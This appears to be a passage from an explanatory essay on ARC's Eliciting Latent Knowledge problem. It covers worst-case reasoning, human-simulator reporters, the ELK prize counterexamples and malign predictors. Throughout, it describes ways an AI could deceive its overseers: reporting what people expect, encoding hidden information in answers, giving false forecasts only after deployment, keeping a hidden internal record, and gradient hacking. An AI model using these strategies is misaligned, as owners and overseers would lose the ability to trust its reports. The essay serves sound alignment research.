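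It is still fair to infer that Christiano's work on the universal prior had some influence on his demand for worst-case solutions, though this is a guess about how his thinking developed. He had been writing about the prior for five years by then, and it had given him a detailed example of a method that looks optimal but generalises catastrophically. In his own account, malign predictors are one of the dangers that a worst-case solution has to handle, and the demand for such a solution would remain even if the universal prior turned out to be harmless.

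The demand for worst-case solutions also did not come from a belief that disaster was likely. When Bergal (2019) interviewed Christiano for a project on optimism about AI, Christiano thought there was no good evidence for confident pessimism.

### Different reasons to assume the worst

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), Buck Shlegeris argues that people make worst-case assumptions for several reasons and often confuse them. Each reason calls for a different answer when somebody objects that a danger is far-fetched.

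| Reason to assume the worst | Example | Answer to "that is far-fetched" |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent is looking for weak points | An unaligned AI seeks a harmful action that ten human reviewers will miss | The opponent selects for strange actions, so the critic must show that there is no opponent or that it could not find one that works |
| Most of the possibilities are bad | Most of the models that training could find are misaligned | The two sides should argue about the real proportions |
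| A general solution should need few assumptions | Cryptographers assume that somebody reads every message | A solution to the hard case will probably work in easier ones too |
| Extra effort matters most in some bad scenarios | Someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely works on scenarios worse than they expect | The scenario is unlikely, but work on it does the most good |
| Many unlikely failures add up | A terrorist joins the team that labels the training data | It probably won't happen, but it is still worth preventing |

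Some arithmetic illustrates the last two. If the chance of success follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve as alignment research advances, a little extra progress changes it about 25 times as much when the chance is 50% as when it is 1% or 99%. If a hundred independent failures each have a probability of 1%, the probability of at least one is about 63%. Shlegeris also mentions Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that people should lean towards pessimism because plans usually go worse than expected.

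Shlegeris had been confusing the first two reasons himself. SGD, the training procedure, does not act as an opponent, though a misaligned model may. If half the policies that SGD might find were safe, developers would have an even chance of getting a safe one. Blocking some of the ways a misaligned model could get through training achieves little, because the model can use another. Making misaligned models rarer helps roughly in proportion, because a model can't do harm if nobody trains it.

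In the bank example, it makes sense to assume the worst about which transfer triggers the model, because a thief or the model itself may be searching for one that does. This does not justify assuming that training will produce such a model. ARC's method makes both assumptions, and the second depends on the cryptographers' argument about generality. The difference between the two assumptions is smaller for a Bayesian mixture, because every hypothesis on its list is present from the start.

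Shlegeris says the argument about generality applies only until someone shows that the pessimistic assumptions make the problem impossible. A comment on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* adds that the worst case is often far easier to think about than a realistic one. It may be the second-simplest assumption, after assuming that the problem never comes up.

### Whether the method leads researchers astray

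Abram Demski, who has written about using the game to clarify confused concepts, regards it as cooperative because both players want a plan that works. The builder mainly guards against overlooking good plans, and the breaker against accepting bad ones. If vague words such as "agent" or "optimisation" keep getting in the way of their arguments, the players learn which concepts need work. A fussy technical objection is encouraging, since a breaker who thought the whole idea hopeless should have looked for a more basic flaw.

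Demski also thinks the game does not need a worst-case standard. A builder can claim that a plan will probably work and state the assumptions behind the claim, and the breaker can then look for counterexamples likely enough to undermine it. This version would suit researchers who accept Shlegeris's point that the frequency of bad models matters. It also avoids a common misreading. A breaker who says that an AI trained on rewards might tamper with the reward signal means only that the rewards cannot rule this out, but people tend to hear a prediction that it will happen.

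Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, objected that the game draws researchers away from likely solutions. Turner argued that they discard simple proposals in response to speculative dangers, until they are working in a "tiny and contorted part" of the space of possible methods. Turner gave the example of an agent built from a network trained to predict and imitate, then rewarded for approaching a diamond. The breaker points out that the agent might learn to care about the reward process instead. Turner agreed, but thought the early rewards could well lead the agent to care about diamonds, using the concept of a diamond the network already had. People could investigate this with experiments on present-day networks, but Turner had often seen them conclude instead that basic reinforcement learning was ruled out.

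Demski replied that the rules already allow for this, since the builder can argue that the counterexample is implausible or test the assumption behind it. Turner agreed that the complaint was about how people had played the game, not about its ideal form. They still disagreed, because Demski doubted how much such tests could show. He compared them to checking the ground on this side of a hill, which tells people little about the landscape on the other side, where very capable systems are.

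Turner's criticism is strongest when researchers treat a broken proposal as a bad one. A counterexample shows that a method can fail but not how often, so it counts equally against a method that fails in one world in a thousand and one that fails in nearly all of them. Someone who must choose a safety method for a model next month needs to know how often it fails, while someone looking for an algorithm that will last for decades can do without knowing this for a while, provided that other people are working on the likely failures.

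A related complaint is that no real network resembles the tidy reasoners in Christiano's stories. Christiano agreed, but expected powerful networks to include steps that look like logical deduction or updating probabilities. He also knew of no alignment proposal that works because a model is messy. People are more likely to understand some part of a messier model, but less likely to understand all of it. If a method worked for simple reasoning but failed for complicated reasoning, the game could move on to the complicated cases.

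It is also unclear whether anyone could tell that an algorithm had met the standard. A commenter on the 2018 post thought that adversarial training might conceivably find every serious failure, but saw no way to be confident that it had. The commenter expected formal verification to need orders of magnitude more checks than training. Christiano, who like the commenter had no measurements, answered that verification might add little overhead if the safety property is easy to satisfy and the task itself uses most of the model's capacity.

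There is better evidence that the method is fast. One reader of the ELK report took about five hours to learn the problem thoroughly and another hour to come up with a proposal and a counterexample to it. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center judged 30 proposals from 25 people in a public competition and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. It also published counterexamples to several other suggestions. But rejecting ideas quickly does not necessarily bring researchers closer to one that survives. The ELK report expected significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem is hard.

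ARC's approach has since changed. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) returned to the example of the diamond and the cameras and proposed a different way to tell whether the diamond is safe or merely looks safe. By May 2025, when David Matolcsi published an essay on obstacles in ARC's agenda, that agenda included estimating low probabilities, which is relevant to ruling out rare failures. In 2026, Christiano described ARC's aim as finding mechanistic explanations. Researchers with that aim could require a method that explains any model training might produce, or they could accept one that works on the models developers actually build.

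## Reporters that tell people what they expect to hear

In most rounds of the builder-breaker game, ARC assumed that the predictor had no goal of its own, so any wrong answer about the diamond had to come from the reporter. ARC kept finding the same bad reporter, and most of its training strategies are designed to get rid of it.

### Two reporters with the same score

The goal in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* is a direct translator, a reporter that answers according to what the predictor knows. The worry is that training will produce a human simulator, which answers as a person would after seeing only the video and the action sequence.

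Developers could get reliable training answers by letting a weak AI operate the vault. It might tamper with the camera, but so clumsily that anyone watching would notice. People can label these episodes correctly, so both reporters answer every training question correctly and have the same loss. The data therefore doesn't determine which reporter gradient descent will find.

The two reporters would score equally well on perfect labels, but mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a strict version of this. If an evaluator makes mistakes in training that a model can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally under all changes of circumstances ends up simulating the evaluator. Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling errors aside, since they saw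 plausible remedies. For example, developers could penalise an answer only when people are confident that another is better. A reporter that needed only 10,000 examples could also tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000.

The difference between them is clearest when the predictor is a Bayes net, a network of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. The predictor fixes the variables for the actions and the first part of the video, computes probabilities for all the others, and reads off the rest of the video. The people who label the data also have a Bayes net, but with different variables. Theirs might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack", while the predictor's might have one for every point in space, recording what is there.

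The direct translator works like a dictionary. For each human variable, it applies a function to some of the predictor's variables. To locate the diamond, it goes through the points in space until it finds one that contains a diamond, then checks which human category that point falls into. The human simulator copies over only the actions and the video, and does the rest of the reasoning in the human net. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* gives a formula for what an idealised human would answer. Let s be a possible history of the world as people model it, O(s) what they would observe in that history, and ω what they actually observe. The answer to a question q is then

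HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω)).

The human simulator computes this with the forecast video as ω. The direct translator also applies Answer, but to probabilities translated from the predictor's internal state. Suppose people who saw the diamond on video would put the chance of a hidden screen and a theft at one in 10,000, while the predictor's estimate is 98%. The human simulator then reports that the diamond is almost certainly safe, while the direct translator reports that it is almost certainly gone.

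Christiano and colleagues have no general account of what the translating functions should be or why they should exist. The builder-breaker game requires only cases where the right translation is obvious but training might still fail to produce it.

### Teaching the labellers more

One way to break the tie is to label situations that a viewer would misjudge. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the viewers, and then labels the result. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. A viewer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and concludes that the camera is working. A reporter that simulates this viewer gives the same wrong answer.

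The breaker replies with a better simulator, which draws the best conclusions it can within human understanding. It checks for all hundred flaws and finds number 9. It fails only when the SmartVault exploits something no human knows about, such as a physical effect in transistors that corrupts the camera's memory, so no human operator could have planned such an attack for the training data.

The builder then brings in AI assistants to expand what people know. Christiano and colleagues generously assume that techniques such as debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge, produce assistants that do science and report it honestly. The breaker objects that gradient descent and science acquire knowledge in different ways, and that gradient descent may need much less computation for some kinds of knowledge. Training a future network to predict how proteins fold could take far less computation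 than training one that also explains why. An ELK solution is allowed only slightly more computation than the predictor alone, so people may reach that limit before they understand everything the predictor knows. A reporter that simulates these better-informed people would still pass every test they could set.

Imitative generalization is meant to close that gap by searching directly for the change to people's model of the world that would most improve their forecasts. The breaker responds with a counterexample based on ontology mismatch.

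### Concepts that do not line up

An ontology is the set of things and properties that a model uses to describe the world. The model that forecasts best may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a thief, or the same names may refer to different things in it. People who adopted such a model could forecast the video perfectly and still not know whether the diamond was in the vault.

The standard example of a mismatch between an AI's concepts and people's is an AI that thinks in atoms while people think in solid objects. Christiano and colleagues find this example useful for picturing the problem but unlikely in practice. An AI might also use higher-level concepts than people do, and predict societies from principles that don't involve any individual's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, where part of the AI's computation doesn't correspond to any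 concept people would recognise.

The right answer can be clear even when the AI's concepts don't match people's. Suppose people explain influenza by miasma, or bad air, and the AI explains it by viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the AI should confirm that there was miasma if a virus spread among them, because the virus produces the pattern people use the word for, but not if someone poisoned them. This example illustrates what Christiano and colleagues mean by translation, though they would not accept it as a counterexample to an ELK proposal because the idea of miasma is too vague.

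"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also compares the problem to being given the program that runs our universe as a simulation. Discovering the program's rules through science might have taken tens of thousands of years, but people who had the program might match its parts to familiar objects within a few years. The correct match might be obvious once they found it, but a worst-case solution would have to specify how they would recognise the correct match for any program.

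Researchers disagree about how much of this to expect. *Natural Latents* (2025) cites ample evidence that people and AI systems converge on similar internal concepts, but notes that the mathematics to guarantee this is missing. It looks for conditions under which two agents that make the same forecasts using different hidden variables can translate between those variables. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) assumes that a very capable model's features map onto human ones through an exact linear translation, and cites experiments that found human concepts represented linearly in existing models. That assumption may be reasonable when designing an oversight method, but it excludes the case the breaker relies on.

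### Penalising the human simulator

If the data can't separate the two reporters, changing the training objective might separate them. The builder can add a penalty for some feature of how the reporter works, chosen so that the human simulator receives a larger penalty than the other reporter.

Penalising complexity does not always favour the direct translator over the human simulator. The simulator has to contain the whole human net, while the translator needs only the dictionary, but the human net has a fixed size and the dictionary grows with the predictor. Christiano and colleagues construct an example in the Game of Life, where the predictor tracks every cell and people see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. People recognise seven kinds of object by how these counts change. The translator must store the exact pattern of cells for each kind, and a pattern twice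 as large takes twice as much storage. The simulator stores only how the objects behave, and the storage this takes grows more slowly, so the simulator is simpler than the translator when the objects are large enough.

A penalty on computation time seems better, because a translator that looks up the answer in the predictor should be quicker than a simulator that reasons through a person's whole view of the world, but the translator can be slower if the predictor is large enough. As an example with invented numbers, if the human net has a billion variables and each takes 1,000 operations per question, the simulator uses 10^12 operations, whatever the size of the predictor. If the translator examines 1% of the predictor's variables and spends 10 operations on each, it uses more operations than the simulator once the predictor has more than 10^13 variables.

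| Variables in the predictor | Direct translator | Human simulator | Cheaper reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^10 | 10^9 operations | 10^12 operations | Translator, by a factor of 1,000 |
| 10^13 | 10^12 operations | 10^12 operations | Neither |
| 10^15 | 10^14 operations | 10^12 operations | Simulator, by a factor of 100 |

The amount of computation the simulator needs stays constant only if its reasoning is easy. Suppose the video makes sense only if a particular five of the vault's 100 components failed together. There are about 75 million ways to choose five, and a simulator that reasoned through each one separately would need about 7.5 × 10^19 operations. The predictor has already found the explanation and the translator can reuse it, so translation takes far less computation than simulation, even in the last row.

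The builder would therefore want training data full of such puzzles. They must be hard for the simulator, but the predictor must solve them and people must know the answers. An encrypted message would not help, because it would defeat both reporters. The simulator might also find a shortcut that takes less computation than translating. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a clever dataset would work, and thought this counterexample left more hope than the earlier ones.

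In another proposal, the builder penalizes the reporter for all the computation needed to produce the values it reads, plus its own computation. The human simulator needs the forecast video, which the predictor computes last, while the translator can stop as soon as the predictor has computed where the diamond is. Suppose a robber puts up a fake screen that later rips. The translator can report the theft at once, but the simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the rip will expose the robber.

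The breaker imagines a cautious robber who first tampers with the camera so that it will always show a diamond, then steals the real one only if nobody can find out. Once the camera has been tampered with, people will believe the diamond is safe whether or not he steals it. A reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it establishes either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. If this shortcut ever helps in training, the reporter may learn it, and it will then report that this diamond is safe.

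The builder's next idea is to penalise a reporter more heavily the more predictors it would work with. A translator is specific to its predictor. It might detect the diamond by testing whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would be meaningless in another predictor. The human simulator, however, works with any predictor that represents video in the same way. But the simulator can avoid the penalty by spot-checking the predictor before each answer and outputting nonsense if it finds the wrong one. It then works with only one predictor and takes almost no extra time to run. It must store a description of the right predictor, but this can be short even when the predictor is enormous, as it would be if the same few physical laws governed every atom.

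Christiano and colleagues also considered checking a reporter's answers across many inputs. Suppose a harmless-looking action X gives a 49% chance of undetectable tampering and a 1% chance of stopping the thief, and people think the chance of tampering after X is only 1%. The diamond then looks safe about half the time. In these cases the human simulator gives equal probability to tampering and a real rescue, as rival explanations. Over many inputs, it reports each of them 25% of the time and both together 0.5% of the time, although independent events with those frequencies would coincide about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports 49%, 1% and 0.5%, which is what independence predicts. Overseers could penalise the human simulator's suspicious pattern of answers without knowing how X works.

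A bad reporter could look for such patterns and adjust its answers to hide them. It could do this with little computation by using a model only slightly better than the human one to find people's mistakes, without running the full predictor again. Christiano and colleagues thought this counterexample was far from conclusive.

### Making translation pay for itself

Before the ELK report, Christiano tried another way around the complexity problem in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021). It starts from a network whose model of the world already includes people. To simulate a human answer, the network only has to look up what the modelled person would say, whereas translating its world model into ordinary language takes a full set of rules. In Christiano's illustration, the world model takes a trillion bits (N), the lookup 1,000 and the translation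 rules 10,000. A preference for simplicity therefore selects the simulator, at N + 1,000 bits, over the translator, at N + 10,000.

The first step of the scheme offsets the bits needed to specify the rules. The network has two output heads, one for translating and one for the lookup, and training specifies it in two stages. The first stage covers both heads and half of the world model, but nothing about how people answer questions, and takes N/2 + 11,000 bits. The second fills in the rest, on the condition that the two heads agree on the training questions. If only one in 2^10,000 possible ways to fill it in contains people who use language correctly, this condition reduces the bits needed by 10,000. The total is then (N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000, the same as for the simulator.

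To break the tie, the second step adds examples where a simple labelling process makes a mistake that a more careful, AI-assisted process catches, so the simple simulator no longer fits the data. Christiano supposed that simulating the careful process would take 2,000 bits, for a total of N + 2,000, so the honest network would be simpler by 1,000 bits. The third step keeps errors out of the data by comparing two answers at a time and recording only the clear cases. Christiano called these assumptions "somewhat-heroic" and did not expect the details to last.

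*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up that came out of work with Christiano, explains why the agreement condition doesn't favor honesty. The condition in effect gives the network information that it would otherwise have to specify itself, but a dishonest network can get information the same way. Its second output could check whether one part of each training input can be predicted from the rest. Only a good world model meets this condition, so the condition determines most of the world model, probably including how people talk. An honest network could impose both conditions, but the agreement condition would then add little information. The honest network would still have to specify its translation rules, so it would lose to the dishonest one.

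A repaired version requires the two heads to agree on every possible input, not only on the training data. People are wrong about many things, so the condition can apply only to questions that the modelled human ought to understand. The simplest way to satisfy it is with a modelled human who understands nothing, which the follow-up calls "rocks for brains". The two heads then never have to agree, so the condition saves nothing. The follow-up describes this as essentially fatal to the repaired scheme, as the first problem was to the original. It suggests limiting the condition to basic facts that a program could identify without a model of a human, but doesn't work out how.

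By the end of 2021, Christiano and colleagues had stopped focusing on a simulator that borrows the predictor's model of people. Stopping a reporter from borrowing that model would not solve the problem, because the reporter could build its own and still be simpler than the translator.

### The ELK prize

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had received 197 proposals by the end of its competition in February 2022. Its *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. Proposals qualified for a prize if the judges thought they overcame every counterexample published so far. ARC therefore needed new counterexamples to the winning proposals, and it found one for each of the main families of proposals. Most submissions explored approaches that ARC had already considered.

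The most popular winning idea was to train a reporter that is useful to another AI. A second model uses the reporter's answers for some task, usually guessing the predictor's internal state, and the reporter earns a reward when the answers help. Honest answers should give the second model more information about what the predictor knows than a human simulator's answers, which leave out whatever people can't see.

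A dishonest reporter can hide the useful information in its choice of words. ARC gave only honourable mentions to proposals with this weakness. Better versions removed variation in wording and required answers to be consistent with each other, but the reporter could still encode the information in its answers about facts that the video leaves open. In an extreme case, it could invent events on the dark side of the moon as a code for the predictor's state. Developers can avoid irrelevant questions like that, but people often can't tell whether someone has tampered with the camera, so the reporter could use its answer to that question as part of the code as well.

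Sam Marks proposed that a reporter's answers should change gradually when the world does. In a hypothetical series of robberies, the screen goes up in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of the video. The ninth and tenth robberies are almost identical, and the direct translator describes them in almost the same way. The human simulator reports a theft the first nine times, then reports that all is well. But it is hard to measure how much the world has changed. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" changes its state only slightly but greatly changes what the state represents, so the direct translator's answers would jump too.

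ARC's counterexamples to several other proposals follow a similar pattern:

| Proposal | Why it might favour translation | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Let the reporter read only a few of the predictor's internal values | The translator needs the values for the diamond, the simulator those for the whole video | What people will believe may depend on fewer values than what is true |
| Compress the predictor's state but keep the answers to many questions | Compression removes the details needed to simulate a viewer | The best compression may itself simulate a person and keep only what that person would conclude |
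| Use the reporter to change one fact in the predictor, rerun it and check that the new answers make sense | A real change of fact has sensible consequences | The reporter can treat a small change in one place as a coded instruction and simulate a person imagining that fact |
| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | Updating a translator takes less than switching to simulation | A predictor may add an entirely new way of forecasting, and simulation may be the cheaper way to cover it |
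| Let the predictor hand part of its reasoning to a model of a human | Accurate descriptions get useful work done | The reporter can describe a fictional computer running whatever calculation the predictor needs |

Nearly all of these counterexamples assume that simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating. Some also make another pessimistic assumption, such as that the best compression can be computed quickly. If translation is simple and fast in real networks, many of the proposals might work, and some might be unnecessary. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues already thought it plausible that translation would be complicated for existing networks, but they had not measured this.

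### Since the prize

No proposal published since the contest appears to have met ARC's standard. In 2026, Friedl and colleagues still treated ELK as an open problem and proved a limit on one kind of solution. Suppose an evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong in some other situation, and nothing in the training method selects among agents that do equally well in training. The method may then produce an agent that simulates the evaluator. The proof assumes that people and the agent describe the world with the same variables, so this can happen even without an ontology mismatch.

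The theorem does not rule out the penalties in the ELK report or the prize entries, because each is meant to make training prefer some reporters over others with the same score. It shows that the methods it does cover can't guarantee honesty, but not how often they would produce an honest agent.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) takes up an approach that several contestants had suggested. The method trains a language model under oversight of varying quality, telling it how good the oversight is, and then asks it in deployment to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. The Alignment Research Center had objected to similar contest entries because a model might learn to predict what the labelling process produces at each stated level of quality, and could then answer arbitrarily when given a level that never occurred in training. This worst-case objection seems to apply to the newer method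 too.

Christiano and colleagues also considered what to do if a powerful AI arrived before the problem was solved. They would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. A reporter that did well in training but fails on a new plan has probably learned to simulate people, so it would give a reassuring answer when people would be reassured. A warning from even one reporter therefore deserves attention, provided that nobody has trained the reporters to raise alarms or to disagree for the sake of it. The researchers expected this approach to fail for large models that run their own learning processes.

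Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%. In 2021, the group was most excited about examining why a reporter's answers are consistent with each other. The direct translator's answers are consistent because the predictor's model of the world is, while the human simulator's are consistent because it searches for a story that people would find coherent. Explaining the consistency might therefore expose the simulator even when its answers look perfect. The breaker had no clear counterexample, mainly because nobody could yet define what counts as an explanation.

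## When the predictor itself is adversarial

The reporters in ARC's contest all read from a predictor that did nothing but forecast the camera footage. If the SmartVault's predictor instead contains a malign hypothesis, the predictor might give a false forecast when it matters most, or keep its internal state in a form that the reporter misreads. A related failure could occur without deception if the predictor concluded that somebody is simulating the vault. It would then be unclear what a question about the diamond refers to.

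### A false forecast at a chosen moment

ARC described the basic case in 2022. A neural network trained to predict videos uses its model of the world to pick whatever outputs it expects to produce the most paperclips. During training, it forecasts accurately because it concludes that it must do so to survive. After deployment, it decides that deliberately wrong answers would help a robot rebellion.

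In the vault example, suppose the owner is considering a plan that opens a service door at 3 a.m. A thief would walk in and take the diamond, and the untampered camera would show an empty pedestal. But the predictor outputs a video of the diamond on its pedestal, so the search picks the plan. The system carries it out, and the owner learns of the theft from the real video.

In the earlier example of the screen, the predictor correctly forecast a misleading camera image. Here the camera works, but the forecast is false. Extra cameras can help the owner discover the error only after the plan runs, because the same predictor forecasts what every camera will show.

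The predictor could also forecast thefts that would never happen. If nine plans out of ten would protect the diamond, it could show an empty pedestal for those nine so that the owner chooses the tenth. The owner would never run the other nine, so they would never learn that those forecasts were false.

To choose when to misbehave, the predictor has to distinguish a real decision from a training example. Christiano and colleagues thought that a sufficiently powerful learned model would probably "know" whether an input could have appeared in training. They were discussing a predictor that reasons to get a low training loss, but a malign hypothesis could use the same ability.

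### A state that the reporter misreads

A predictor that correctly forecasts a tampered camera must represent the tampering somewhere, but not necessarily in the same place every time. The translator described earlier detects the diamond by testing whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal. A malign hypothesis could make these variables track whether the diamond is present throughout training, while keeping a second record of the diamond elsewhere. On the night of the theft, it updates only the second record and computes its forecast from that. Variables 38 and 187 are still equal, so the reporter answers that the diamond is on its pedestal.

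The forecast can be perfectly accurate in this case. If the thief uses a screen, the camera will go on showing a diamond, so comparing the forecast with the real video reveals no error. The hypothesis therefore loses no weight for misleading the reporter, although it would for a false forecast.

An adversarial hypothesis would still need a rough idea of how the reporter works. Under the rules of ELK, developers can train the predictor first and the reporter later. If they do, the hypothesis has to guess what a future reporter will read. A model that could steer its own training (gradient hacking) would have more ways to prepare. Maintaining a second record also takes computation that an honest hypothesis could use for forecasting.

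The closest argument from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is about reporters, not predictors. Some contestants proposed to catch a human simulator by checking whether people could easily adapt the reporter to predict human behaviour. ARC replied that any reporter has a more complicated version that gives the same answers but can't easily be adapted to other tasks. In the extreme case, cryptographic obfuscation might scramble a program so that nobody could do anything with it except run it. The argument doesn't depend on the program being a reporter, so a predictor could in principle hide its second record the same way, though this doesn't show that training would ever produce such a predictor.

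A direct translator would, by definition, read the second record. The reporter that compares variables 38 and 187 acts as a direct translator in training but not on the night of the theft. A hidden record is therefore a problem for ELK even on a strict reading, because the definition excludes this failure but does not provide a way to train a reporter that avoids it.

### A diamond inside a simulation

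Matolcsi's honest predictor, which believed it was probably in a simulation, creates a different difficulty. ARC mentions a similar AI under the heading "Other weird stuff". This AI concludes that somebody most likely built its simulation to influence predictors like it. It usually forecasts sensibly, but at key moments it expects the simulators to "cash in" their influence by introducing an error. To an observer, it behaves like the deceptive video predictor, although it reports what it believes.

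A diamond in a physical vault is an arrangement of carbon atoms, while a diamond in a simulated vault is a data structure that some program draws as a diamond. If the reporter counts only carbon atoms as a diamond, it will report that there is no diamond in the simulated vault, whatever the plan. If it also counts the data structure, it will report that the diamond is safe as long as the simulators keep it there. Neither report helps an owner who wants to know about a physical vault.

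Suppose the predictor is 99% sure that it is in a simulation, where the simulated diamond will stay put with a probability of 99.9%. In the remaining 1%, the vault is physical and a thief will take the diamond with a probability of 98%. A reporter that counts simulated diamonds and averages over both cases gives

0.99 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.02 ≈ 0.989.

The reporter outputs that the diamond is almost certainly safe, which accurately translates the predictor's overall belief. But if the vault is physical, the useful figure was the predictor's 2% probability that the diamond is safe in that case.

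The owner could ask whether the diamond will still be there if this vault is a physical building. This works only if the predictor has computed what would happen in a physical vault, which it might not do for a possibility to which it assigns a probability of 1%.

*Is ELK enough?* describes how a predictor could lose track of a physical diamond to save computation, without any simulators or malign hypothesis. In its example, the AI's plan feeds every sensor the data that sensor would have recorded if nobody had acted, until the plan ends. Once this starts, the physical diamond no longer affects the forecast, so a lazy predictor stops tracking it and reuses its one diamond variable for the diamond in the fake data. Even a direct translator then answers "Yes" when the owner asks whether the diamond is in the vault, whatever has happened to the real one.

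The owner would do better to ask whether someone has tampered with the sensors. The predictor must know that they have, or it could not safely have stopped tracking the diamond. But another plan defeats this question too, by building a child AI that is smarter than the predictor. The predictor can't foresee what the child will do, but it can foresee that the cameras will show the usual scene, just as someone playing chess against Magnus Carlsen can predict losing without predicting his next move. The predictor may never work out whether the child tampers with the sensors, so the owner has to ask whether the plan creates an AI that could do so. The essay does not claim that such predictors are likely, and in each of its examples some further question would reveal the problem. The worry is that the owner would have to think of every such question in advance.

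Philosophers disagree about whether a simulation is a kind of deception. David Chalmers's book *Reality+* concludes that living in a simulation would not threaten our knowledge of the world. *Illusory World Skepticism* replies that deception remains possible even if simulated things are real. If Chalmers is right, the simulated diamond may count as a diamond, which would settle one part of the translation. The owner still would not know whether the simulators are about to change what they show.

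Christiano and colleagues try to avoid such puzzles by asking why things look the way they do. If an AI creates a strawberry from scratch, the owner can ask where it came from, without the reporter having to decide whether it is really a strawberry. An ordinary strawberry has a history of plants and seeds that goes back to before the AI did anything unusual. Applied to the vault, this test separates a diamond that stayed put from a copy made to look the same. But if the predictor believes in simulators, its explanation of every diamond ends with them, whether or not a thief has taken the diamond, so a reporter that flags unusual histories would flag every case. The case may not count against an ELK proposal, because the breaker has to show that the model knew its answer was wrong, and this predictor believes its mistaken answer.

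### What the owner sees

The table below compares plans that end with the diamond gone. When the predictor is honest, the thief puts up a screen and the camera keeps showing a diamond. When the predictor is malign, nobody tampers with the camera and the predictor gives a false forecast. An honest reporter is a direct translator, and a dishonest one is a human simulator. The malign hypothesis is assumed to know where the diamond is.

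| Predictor | Reporter | Forecast video | "Is the diamond safe?" | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | A diamond | "No" | The owner rejects the plan |
| Honest | Dishonest | A diamond | "Yes" | The owner runs the plan, and the real camera still shows a diamond |
| Malign | Honest | A diamond | "No" | The owner rejects the plan, without learning that the video was false |
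| Malign | Dishonest | A diamond | "Yes" | The owner runs the plan, and the real camera shows an empty pedestal |

Before choosing a plan, the owner sees the same things whether the predictor is malign or honest. An honest reporter protects the owner in both cases, but its "No" looks like a warning about a screen. To tell the two apart, the owner would have to ask a further question, such as whether the real camera will show what the forecast shows. An honest reporter would say yes in the first row and no in the third. It would be hard to train a reporter to answer this question, though, because a malign predictor forecasts well in training, so a reporter that always said yes would almost always be right.

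A malign predictor that makes a false forecast is easier to catch afterwards than a dishonest reporter, because the camera still works and can show the theft. If the predictor is honest but the reporter is not, the owner may never discover the theft. A malign predictor could also keep the theft hidden without making a false forecast, by waiting for a plan that fools the camera and hiding its knowledge from the reporter.

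### What the ELK report assumes

Christiano and colleagues want an AI to report what it knows "no matter how SGD shapes its mind internally", and they make no exception for strategic predictors. They write that a general solution must cope with predictors that learn goal-directed heuristics, contain internal competition and selection, or pick up ways of thinking that they observe in their environment. A malign hypothesis could arise in any of these ways.

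None of ARC's counterexamples contains an adversarial predictor. According to *Prizes for ELK proposals*, all of ARC's counterexamples at that point came from a mismatch between the predictor's Bayes net and the human's. The ELK report discusses learned optimisation mainly in an appendix, where it works through two cases.

In one case, the predictor trains a small model of its own. The small model may have latent knowledge too, so the main reporter needs to train an inner reporter to read it. The danger is that the main reporter is instead a "meta-human-simulator", which trains the inner reporter to say what people would say. In the other case, the predictor has a scratchpad, which could be pen and paper. It uses an inner model of the world to choose notes that will improve its forecast. This predictor makes plans, but only to achieve a low training loss, not to influence who gets the diamond.

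The appendix offers three tentative ideas:

- People could use imitative generalization to learn the inner model in a form they can work with, and then apply ELK to it directly.
- The reporter could supply a certificate, which is evidence that an answer is good. It might show, for instance, that the answer came from the fastest function that answers many questions well.
- Developers could do nothing special and hope that the objective they use for the reporter carries over to the inner process.

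Christiano and colleagues doubted that doing nothing would work for the predictor with the scratchpad, because the predictor might recognise inputs that could never occur in training and behave pathologically on them. They had "very little idea" how hard ELK would be for learned optimisers.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* discusses deception more directly when it explains how ELK fits into a larger plan for alignment, but the potential deceiver there is a new policy rather than the predictor. The plan's last step trains this policy on rewards constructed with the help of ELK, and the policy might behave well in training and seek power afterwards. The report says the techniques that solve ELK should also apply directly to this problem, since both require training to prefer an honest policy over another with the same loss.

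Christiano's interest in the subject also began with strategic AI. He first considered the case where gradient descent produces a "competent consequentialist", a capable agent that chooses its actions for their results. This led him to look for ways to learn what such an agent knows without training the agent. Ontology identification was the first serious obstacle, because people given the agent's model of the world might still be unable to tell whether its proposed actions were dangerous.

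### Whether ELK has to cover malign predictors

The strongest reason to include malign predictors is that the worst-case standard lets the breaker choose one. Christiano and colleagues started with ontology identification instead, but they treated it as the base case and expected any solution for learned optimisers to build on it.

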